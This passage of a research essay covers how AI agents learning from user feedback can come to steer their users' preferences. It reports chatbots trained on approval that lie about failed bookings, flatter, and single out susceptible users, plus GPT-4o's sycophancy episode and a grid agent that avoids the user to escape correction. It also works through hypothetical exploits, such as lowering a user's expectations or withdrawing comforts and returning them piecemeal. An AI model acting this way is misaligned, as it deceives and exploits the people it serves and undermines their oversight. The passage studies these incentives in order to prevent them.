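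People's reactions to AI fade in this way too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a language model sought a personal relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for a short conversation every weekday over four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two kinds throughout the month.

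A reward model trained on first conversations would give warmth nearly three times as much weight as one trained on conversations a month later. Giving newer ratings more weight doesn't fix this, and can make it worse, because the newest ratings after any change are also the most inflated by novelty. An agent could reasonably give less weight to what the woman tells it in her first weeks with something new.

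Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, built adaptation into a model of people using a recommender system:

π(t+1) = π(t) + γ(π̄ − π(t))

Here π(t) is a list of numbers describing a user's tastes at time t, π̄ is her baseline, and γ is now the speed at which she returns to it. The equation resembles the adaptation-level equation, but its baseline is closer to a set point, because it stays fixed and her tastes drift back to it whatever the system recommends.

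How a learned reward should be updated depends on whether changes in taste last. If tastes return to a fixed baseline, a long record of what someone usually likes may predict next year's preferences better than last week's enthusiasm does, so discounting old data can make predictions worse. If tastes change and don't return, recent data are the better guide.

The experiments that Curmei and colleagues cite can't settle which is true, because they measured how quickly people tire of one particular thing. Students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points out of 100 over three days. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute in, and enjoyment of a painting by about 12 points over three viewings of 15 seconds each. Pictures from an image search lost between 1.75 and 7.75 points over six short viewings. None of these results shows a person's general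 taste in music or art returning to an earlier state. Someone bored with a song may simply want a different song, which the equation can't represent because its result doesn't depend on the content. Curmei and colleagues ran only simulations, and they say their models need testing against real data before being used in a real system.

### Keeping notes on what a person wants

A written memory avoids some of these problems, because one clear sentence can replace years of outdated choices. But people often mention what has happened to them without saying what they now want.

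*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make that step, using six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, without announcing the change. The models had to choose which of five replies suited the user now. The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. When a preference had changed, an average of 29.2% of the wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if mistakes were spread evenly across the four wrong replies.

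That excess is modest. The models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their difficulty had little to do with change. Li and colleagues had removed every question that any of five models could answer without the history, which lowers all the scores. In a smaller test of 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did no better when they got only the relevant conversations than when they got the full six months. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

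The usual memory tools didn't help. Searching the history for relevant passages lowered accuracy for every model Li and colleagues tried it on, since a conversation about a promotion doesn't look relevant to a question about styles of advice. The two newer models also did worse when they took notes and answered from those than when they read the conversations themselves.

Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks, and their data suggest that an agent should be cautious about inferring new preferences from life events. Participants named six preferences that a planned event might affect and rated them before and after the event. In 17.5% of 470 cases, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be ordinary variation in how people answer. An agent that assumed a promotion had changed the woman's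 tastes would therefore usually be wrong, but a change is likely enough to justify asking her.

Notes are more useful for this if they include a date and a reason. An agent that has recorded why the woman wanted more space can ask whether she still wants it if her mother moves into a care home.

### When users expect more from AI

The woman may also get used to the agent itself. Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, propose that people adapt to better AI much as they adapt to a raise. In their account, satisfaction S grows with the logarithm of capability C, while the user's reference point R catches up with what she has experienced:

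S = k log(C) + b

R(t+1) = R(t) + γ(C(t) − R(t))

The second equation is the same update rule as before. The paper also describes a sequence of stages, from early excitement through declining returns to a plateau interrupted by occasional breakthroughs.

The curve and the stages are conjecture, as is the claim that together they explain users' satisfaction with AI. Ganuthula and colleagues base them on earlier research into other technologies and happiness, and don't fit the equations to data on AI users. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, still lists as future work a direct test of whether better benchmark scores make users more satisfied.

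Only the moving reference point can make satisfaction fade. The logarithmic curve doesn't describe adaptation, because it makes satisfaction depend only on capability. Someone who kept the same assistant for ten years would stay equally pleased with it. If capability doubled every year, her satisfaction would rise by the same amount every year, whereas on a hedonic treadmill it would keep returning to its earlier level.

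*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides good evidence for that part. It studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, a tie or "both are bad". The study used only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. For the 14 pairs that people compared often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

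Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, presumably because they had used better models elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one round didn't make a voter harsher in the next, so the shift seems to be slow. The records don't include the text of the questions, and people may have asked harder ones in ways the researchers' controls missed. Still, harshness also rose among easy questions in English.

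People don't always become harder to please as they get used to something. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, participants in every condition found the chatbot more competent and useful as the sessions went on. They may have been learning how to use it, whereas the Arena voters were judging old models while better ones kept appearing.

Rising standards can mislead an agent that learns from scores. If the woman gives its work an 8 in the first year and a 7 in the third, it may conclude that its habits have got worse and drop some that still serve her well. Comparisons made at the same time are safer. If her standards rise and both options lose c points, the gap in the Bradley-Terry formula stays the same:

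(r(A) − c) − (r(B) − c) = r(A) − r(B)

The Arena votes fit this. In 2024, "both are bad" votes kept rising, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

But comparisons alone can't show whether either option is good enough. If better assistants exist, the woman is right to expect more, and an agent that corrected for her rising standards and then ignored them would serve her badly. Chen and colleagues show how to measure the shift without discarding it. They used votes on other, unchanged models to estimate how much voters' harshness changed each month. Subtracting that change cut the average upward trend in a model's "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A personal agent could occasionally ask the woman to rerate a plan from the first year, much as it could use imaginary lives to check her life satisfaction scale. If her rating of that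 plan has also dropped from 8 to 7, the agent can ask her what she now expects.

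## When repeated updating rewards manipulation

An agent that asks the woman what she now expects may get an answer it helped to produce. By the third year, it has picked most of the listings she has seen and told her many times how her house compares with others. Each of these actions changes her slightly, and the agent then learns what to do next from her ratings and answers. With monthly updates, this happens 120 times in ten years.

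Repeated updating becomes dangerous when a system scores better because the person changed. The system's objective then has an influence incentive, meaning that changing the person's preferences is part of the best strategy. Repeated updating is not alarming by itself. For example, a man who lives with a good cook may come to expect better food and ask for it without anyone having wronged him.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a test for whether a recommender acts on an incentive to change what users want. They compare the policy it learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users later want. If the two policies ever recommend different things, the system is engaged in what they call user tampering, meaning that it exploits its influence on users' preferences.

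By this test, an agent that starts looking for homes near the woman's sister after she asks is only following her wishes, because it would do the same if nothing it said could change them. Another agent might spend January mentioning how dull the sister's neighbourhood is, because a woman who has given up on moving is easier to please. That agent would have no reason to make these remarks if they couldn't change what she wants.

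A system can learn to manipulate a person without any model of the person's mind. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One cares about politics, and the other has friends in the photographs. The recommender has identical records of them, but the first student is probably more likely to click on an article about national politics. Opinions missing from the records therefore affect clicks, and recommendations can affect those opinions. A system that learns by trial and error which sequences of recommendations get the most clicks can end up increasing clicks by changing opinions, without representing that process anywhere.

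Preventing the system from interfering with its own reward function also doesn't help much. The system leaves the rule "count the clicks" unchanged and changes the person who clicks, since she is part of the world it is supposed to act on.

### Two exploits

Adaptation also creates influence incentives. If the agent's score is how the woman feels, and she feels the gap between her circumstances and her baseline, then lowering her baseline by 2 raises the score as much as improving her house by 2. With an adaptation rate of 0.5, either change adds 4 points in total as the feeling fades. But talking down her expectations costs almost nothing compared with improving the house, and the agent can do it again once her baseline has climbed back to the level of the house she has.

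The agent could lower a buyer's expectations by showing her smaller houses, or by saying that the builders will finish in June when its own forecast is April. Lowering expectations is sometimes honest. The German home buyers overestimated how satisfied they would be in five years, and an agent that told a buyer this would help her. But the agent's score keeps rising even when its forecasts are too pessimistic, so the agent has no incentive to stop at an accurate forecast.

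The other exploit is to take something away at once and return it in pieces. Suppose the agent removes 10 points' worth of the woman's comforts, waits until she has got used to the loss, and then gives them back one point at a time, letting the pleasure of each return fade before the next. Her feelings respond to a gap according to the rule f, with losses counted double:

| Rule for f | Cost of removing 10 | Pleasure from ten returns of 1 | Net |
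|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Square root | 21.6 | 34.1 | +12.5 |
| Logarithm of (1 + gap) | 14.6 | 15.6 | +1.0 |

With the square root, the agent gains 12.5 points, and at the end the woman has exactly what she started with.

This result depends on several assumptions. As with delivering the house in stages, pleasure must grow less than proportionally with the size of the gain. Under the square-root rule, returning everything in n equal parts gives √n times as much pleasure as returning it all at once, so when losses count double, the agent needs at least five returns to produce a net gain. The logarithm curves less near zero, so under that rule the net gain disappears if losses count a little more than double.

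For the scheme to work, she must also adapt to the loss as quickly as to the gains. If she adapts to losses at a rate of 0.25, removing the 10 points causes a total loss of 47.2, and the agent would need twenty returns to make up for it. Each return takes about five periods to fade, so the scheme takes more than fifty years if a period is a year, and about one year if it is a week.

The calculation also leaves out everything she loses besides the feeling of comparison, such as the use of her study while it is gone, and it assumes that she doesn't notice and cancel her subscription. The example is hypothetical and illustrates an incentive. Milder versions are more plausible. For example, an agent that controlled her heating and learned from her ratings could discover by accident that she gave her highest ratings after the house had been cold for a while.

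### Recommenders and simulated users

Experiments can show whether learning systems find strategies like these. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle. Users valued an item more the closer it was to their own direction, and their tastes drifted towards ones they expected the recommender to serve well. The researchers made users' choices more predictable in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could earn more engagement by shifting users' tastes there.

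They trained one recommender to look only at the next choice and another to plan ahead, then scored the items that users picked in three ways, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Tastes used to score the items | Looks one step ahead | Plans further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The tastes she started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The tastes she would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

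A company that measures engagement sees only the top row, where the recommender that plans ahead does clearly better. Judged by the users' original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender had no incentive to change anyone, but it still pushed people in the same direction, less strongly. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a planning system would act on its incentives, so the results show what can happen but don't estimate how often it does.

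In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender made 30 suggestions to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever the recommender showed a partisan user something from the opposing side, she became more likely to click on her own side's articles later. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarized.

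The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. In the first quarter of the session, it mostly worked out which side the user was on. In the second, it mainly showed her the other side's articles, which she rarely clicked on. For the rest of the session, it showed her articles from her own side, which she now clicked on more often. This resembles the scheme of taking comforts away and returning them, since the system accepts an early loss to get more reward from the changed person later. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it couldn't polarize.

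The manipulation brought surprisingly little more reward than a crude strategy that recommended at random for the first ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source. Yet the learning algorithm settled on the polarizing strategy each time the researchers retrained it. Evidently a small advantage can be enough, at least for an algorithm guaranteed to approach the best policy eventually. Commercial recommenders use approximate methods on far messier problems and may never find such a strategy.

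Real people's tastes respond to what a system shows them. In an experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products in various proportions. Each extra exposure raised their rating of a product's proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. But Curmei and colleagues also cite audits of real recommenders that found the recommended content was more varied than what people consumed on their own, and that did not find the strong drift to extremes that theoretical models predict.

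### Language models trained for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar loop with a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users. After each round of conversations, the simulated users gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the process with the new version until the ratings stopped rising.

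Within a few rounds the chatbot behaved badly in all four settings they tried:

- Users who felt tempted by drugs, theft or violence wanted encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it.
- Users who asked it to book a trip couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of travelling.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful heard less and less about the drawbacks.
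- Users with political opinions got strong agreement, however extreme the opinion.

Much of this is flattery that panders to wants people already have. Talking someone out of a trip is closer to the first exploit. The chatbot couldn't deliver the ticket, so it reduced the user's wish for one by asking questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The hesitant users came closest to completing the loop, because those who went ahead with the harmful activity enjoyed it, and their good mood could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

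The researchers also tested what happens when almost everyone gives sensible feedback. In the therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and the background descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent. The chatbot learned to recognize them and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the descriptions identified the susceptible users in some other way. Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge it, whereas a personal agent has years of notes about its only user.

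Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to catch. When they had the chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, so asking an agent whether it is acting in someone's interest is a weak check.

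The theorem by Carroll and colleagues concerned real-time reward over a long enough horizon, but these conversations led to serious harm in only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and didn't make the behaviour noticeably worse. The results also held for Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The main weakness is that all the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the susceptible users' tastes themselves.

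Later work suggests that flattery is hard to keep out of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that when a sycophantic model wrote the preferred answers, the model trained on them picked up its sycophancy. This happened with seven methods that train on preferred and rejected answers, including the one Williams and colleagues used. The training data contained no overt sycophancy, so a filter for flattery would have had nothing to remove.

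Human approval probably isn't the only source of the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how errors in human feedback can lead a model to put agreement above accuracy. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that some researchers had found sycophancy in models before any training on feedback, although another test didn't find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. It also describes an earlier study in which 11 models, in 48% of cases, supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took, so two sisters in an argument could each be told they were right.

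*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) is more troubling for an agent that works in steps. It compared single answers with set-ups in which a model gets feedback, reconsiders and revises. In one of these set-ups, sycophancy rose by an average of 12.8 percentage points across six models, and accuracy fell by 6.3 points. More capable models sometimes drifted further. Repeated checking is the main attraction of iterative value satisfaction, but these results suggest that each check also gives the agent another chance to be sycophantic.

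### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind with real users in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of a user sometimes made the problem worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

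OpenAI's checks before release gave it little warning. Its automated test results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

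OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode is good evidence that training on users' approval can reward a model for flattery, and that a trial with users can miss the problem because they approve of the flattery too. It is much weaker evidence of the whole loop, because the update was live for less than a week and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the company retrained the model on feedback from people whom the flattery had already changed.

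OpenAI said that it would revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should discourage flattery that people soon regret, but it also gives the system a stronger incentive to make its users easier to satisfy, as with recommenders that plan further ahead.

Some users' accounts seem to show the whole loop within one person's relationship with a chatbot. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve people's well-being, discusses reports of delusional spirals. People told a chatbot they were frightened or uncertain about what they were experiencing, and it kept affirming their interpretation when it could have offered a mundane one. Relatives who read the conversations said ordinary supportive phrases had become part of the user's evidence for that interpretation. Each affirmation strengthened the belief, which the user then asked the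 chatbot to affirm again. These reports are about individuals, so they can't show how common such spirals are or whether those people would have become unwell anyway.

### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

People can want something more while enjoying it less, a pattern psychologists know from addiction. Yet companies often measure wanting, through return visits and time spent, and treat it as a sign of liking.

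In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots faded, and users felt less understood by them over time. But in weekly reports, these users were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when their conversations ended than people whose chatbot avoided a relationship, and the difference grew over the month. At the end, they were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

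The month of conversations brought participants no measurable benefit. Compared with relationship-avoiding chatbots, relationship-seeking ones made no difference to emotional health and no significant difference to loneliness and social connection. They lifted mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

Much of the rise in the sadness measure came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access to their chatbot, so it may partly reflect the approaching goodbye. Kirk and colleagues therefore also let people choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of choosing this were about twice as high after a month of conversations as in a separate group who had talked to a chatbot only once, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two groups at random.

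They also grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependency. That is less than the roughly 28% expected by chance if the two changes were unrelated, since wanting rose for 68% of all participants and liking fell for 41%. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, it was one more for every 11.

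Developers could produce this effect without intending to. The moderately warm version got the best ratings for engagement and also produced the most attachment and the greatest demand for future companionship. A company that adjusted warmth to maximize ratings would therefore end up near the setting that maximizes attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that setting.

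Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so people whose month was going badly may have talked more. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether four weeks without one would have been better.

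The two trials had different findings about personal conversations and dependence on AI. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional conversations led to more reliance on the AI than political ones did. Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence among people assigned personal topics than among those who could talk about anything. The trials used different comparison groups, and people who chose their own topics may have chosen ones they found more engaging. A rule against personal conversations would therefore be premature.

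Satisfaction and dependence can also rise together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified "satisfied dependents", companion users who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. They would count as a success on a yearly satisfaction score. The same paper describes Replika users who felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended their chatbot's behaviour, so a provider that withdraws a feature and sells it back would be selling to people who badly want it returned.

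Users can resist manipulation, however. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes people who used the chatbot only for practical tasks after they noticed its flattery. If enough people react that way, companies whose chatbots flatter users will lose business. But one user it quotes began to accept the flattery out of loneliness, so the people who most need protection may be the least likely to leave.

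### What separates manipulation from teaching

Teachers and therapists change people on purpose. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. A useful test of manipulation has to permit these kinds of influence and still rule out the chatbot's flattery.

A test for deception would count the chatbot that lied about bookings as manipulative, but the woman's agent could pass it while lowering her expectations with only genuine listings, all of them small and damp. Extending the test to misleading selections helps, but every adviser has to leave things out, and someone must decide which omissions mislead. The test is also too strict in some cases, such as when teachers tell young children that they can't take 5 from 3. That is false, but few people would call it manipulation.

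Another test is whether the influence bypasses the person's reasoning. In the experiment with invented products, each exposure normally raised ratings by 0.2 points, but only by 0.03 when it drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Some influence apparently works best when people don't think about it, which is a fair reason to be suspicious of it. Yet people learn to like olives in much the same way, and a therapist treating a fear of spiders relies more on repeated contact than on argument. A skilled persuader, on the other hand, can fully engage someone's reasoning while presenting arguments for only one side.

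A person's later approval fails as a standard when the influence itself produced it, though the standard is appealing because it lets her judge for herself. After her assistant soothed away her health worries, Alice sincerely approved of eating badly, but her approval can't justify the soothing that caused it. Adaptation makes this problem worse because people get used to many changes. An agent could often gain some approval by imposing a change and waiting a year, without persuading anyone. Good influence can also fail the test, for example when someone never forgives the teacher who made her learn to read music.

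Asking for consent beforehand avoids that circularity. A man who sees a therapist about his temper has asked someone to change him, and he knows roughly how. Consent works less well for an agent with access to someone's whole life, because nobody can describe on the first day how it might change them over ten years. Small children can't consent to learning to read, and a friend who takes someone to her first opera usually hasn't asked permission to change her taste in music. Consent given later in the relationship may be no more independent of the agent's influence than later approval. After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people were more willing to sign up for another.

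In a series that includes *Premise one* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable and that changes in them can be legitimate or illegitimate, depending on how they happen. Her test is how far the person can direct the change and correct its course. The man in therapy can say that it isn't helping and stop. The woman whose agent filters her listings can't correct the change because she doesn't know it is happening. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that AI systems shouldn't prevent legitimate changes, so an agent can't satisfy Ammann's standard by freezing its user's values.

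This test handles the cases better than the others, but it leaves some hard ones. It isn't clear whether a person's self-determination legitimizes a Ulysses contract, which binds her later self, or rules it out. A lonely user who could delete an app at any time but feels distressed whenever he tries has some control over the change, but nobody has said how much control is enough.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging an AI system by the standards of its role, and the people it affects would have to agree on those standards. This explains why a tutor may try to make a pupil enjoy algebra, while a booking service should not try to make its customers enjoy staying at home. The proposal is less helpful for a personal agent, which may act as a tutor one day and an estate agent the next, and whose user may not know which role it is playing.

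Even the test for user tampering can't determine which influence is legitimate. It would also flag a therapist, who would behave quite differently if talking to clients had no effect on them. She differs from the polarizing recommender because she loses income when a client gets better and stops coming. An agent that scores higher whenever its user expects less gains from lowering those expectations, and its developers can discover this by examining how it is scored, before reading any conversations.

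## Ways to follow changing preferences without steering them

Once developers find that an agent scores higher when its user expects less, they can change how they score it. They can also restrict when it asks questions and how soon it acts on the answers. Proofs or simulations support most of the scoring changes, while the case for these restrictions relies more on common sense and a few small studies.

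### Penalizing shifts away from a baseline

Carroll and colleagues simulated a recommender that planned ahead, and it pulled users' tastes towards one spot. They also trained a version whose objective added together three values for each item a user picked: its value by her current tastes, by her initial tastes, and by the tastes she would have developed with random recommendations. The random recommendations stand in for the inaction baseline. A recommender that shifts her tastes may score higher by her current tastes, but it scores lower by the other two.

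With this objective, value measured by current tastes fell from 7.49 to 5.28, so a company would have given up about 30% of its engagement. Value measured by starting tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21, and by the random-recommendation tastes from −1.09 to 4.57. Some improvement was likely because training now rewarded those scores, but the trade-off looks reasonable.

Developers can't see real people's tastes, so they would need a model that predicts how a recommender will change those tastes. Carroll and colleagues trained one on 7,500 short records of simulated users' choices. A penalized recommender trained only on the model's predictions did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves. The model badly underestimated the harm from a recommender without the penalty, predicting a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36, but it still ranked the penalized recommender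 higher.

The baseline is much harder to estimate for a woman who has used an agent for years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her taste for space would change by about 0.3 a year in an unpredictable direction if the agent did nothing, and that the agent also pushes it up by 0.1 a year. After ten years the agent has raised it by 1. But the uncertainty about where it would have been without the agent is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, so nobody could say with much confidence that the agent had changed her taste at all.

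Developers could reset the baseline every January to whatever she wants by then. They would only have to predict one year ahead, but each new baseline would include the changes the agent had already made to her preferences. If the agent shifted them by 0.1 in the same direction each year, the total shift after ten years would be 1, but no comparison with the baseline would show more than 0.1.

A company could learn more by randomly giving some users a version of the agent that makes no suggestions. With a few thousand people in each group, an average shift of 0.1 would be detectable. The test would be worth running, although it would measure the agent's average influence and couldn't show how much the agent has changed any one user's preferences.

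### Giving no credit for changing the person

Developers can also let a person's preferences change without rewarding the agent for changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of a situation "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. When the agent compares two actions, it calculates the reward for each as if the delicate part developed the way it would under a default action, so changing that part adds nothing to the calculated reward.

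In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because it calculates the value of the short path as if he were still there, even if it pushes him. If he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, a personal agent could follow the woman's new wish to live near her sister and gain nothing by talking her out of it.

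This objective blocks both exploits that adaptation makes possible. If the agent persuades her to lower her expectations by 2, it gains nothing, because its calculation still uses her earlier expectations. If it takes away her comforts and returns them one at a time, it counts a loss while any are missing and no pleasure when they come back.

Unfortunately, it also makes the agent fail to account for adaptation. As with the rules that score by a fixed baseline, the agent would buy the woman the larger house even though she would end up worse off once she got used to it.

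A developer could cut only the causal path from what the agent says to what she expects, and keep the path from the house to her adaptation level. The agent would then correctly forecast how her pleasure in the house fades, and would still gain nothing from gloomy remarks. But it could again gain by taking away her comforts and returning them, because that works through her circumstances. The developer would need a separate rule against it.

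Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences doesn't stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Users' tastes still drifted, though more slowly than under ordinary training, and the recommender lost little accuracy. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat. The method is safe only if preferences are stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do harm by accident, which Farquhar and colleagues admit is hard to prove. Beyond a single step, developers also have to assume a causal model of the person, because they can't work out the required effects from experiments alone.

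### Planning with today's target

An agent that expects its user to correct it may try to avoid her. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines agents that judge every future outcome by their current reward function. In one example, an agent moves around a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, she corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on squares that change the reward function directly.

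An ordinary agent sets its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything. Planning with the current reward function prevents this, because rewriting the function doesn't improve the outcome as the current function measures it. But the agent still avoids the user if it foresees that being corrected would make it stop collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its function will never change has no reason to avoid her, so it walks past her, gets corrected and collects diamonds.

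The second design suits a personal agent, but an agent built this way has no particular reason to seek correction, and it plans badly when a change is foreseeable. A month before the woman's annual review, it might sign a five-year lease to save 3% on the rent, even if she has been hinting that she wants to move. Developers could require her approval for any commitment that runs past the next review.

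### Questions the agent can't rig

An agent that learns its target by asking may be able to choose the answer it gets. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) imagine a child who will take up the career recommended by whichever parent she asks first. Her mother always says banker and her father always says doctor. Success as a banker is worth 10 to her and success as a doctor only 1, so she asks her mother. She already knows what her mother will say, so she learns nothing by asking and has in effect picked her own career.

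Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the agent's actions change what it can expect to learn. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking her mother, whichever career she follows. She still asks her mother, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking her father would have left her better off by the standard of either career. If both parents would say doctor, an agent of this kind may not ask either of them, because until it asks, it gives each career half the weight, and half of 10 is more than 1.

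In an unriggable process, the agent can't change the average of what it expects to learn, but it can still influence which goal it learns. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or as black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals but not the pieces, so that its goal becomes for the other side to win. Each goal is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

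An uninfluenceable process also avoids this, because the right answer depends only on facts that the agent can learn but not change. An agent told to follow whatever instructions are in an envelope an hour from now could write them itself. If it must instead follow the instructions that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched it on, writing its own doesn't change what it has to do.

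The woman's agent could easily rig her January review. Suppose she asks for more space after a weekend at home, but for a flat near her sister after visiting her. An agent that finds space easier to deliver would schedule the review for a Monday after a weekend at home. Fixing the dates and wording in advance prevents this, but the agent can still influence her in the weeks before the review.

Asking what she would have said without the agent also prevents that, but Everitt and colleagues warn that agents that do this may disregard genuine updates. If she took up the cello because the agent mentioned an evening class, the agent would ignore her request for a quiet room, because she would never have played without the agent's suggestion. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious problem for iterative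 value satisfaction, which depends on such modification.

### Ratings after the consequences

People often approve of advice they later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

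In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from a language model that played the customer. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a model had simulated what happened next, such as whether the television the customer bought had the resolution she needed. If the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes, even when the simulation is imperfect.

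They then had 200 people shop with the two chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
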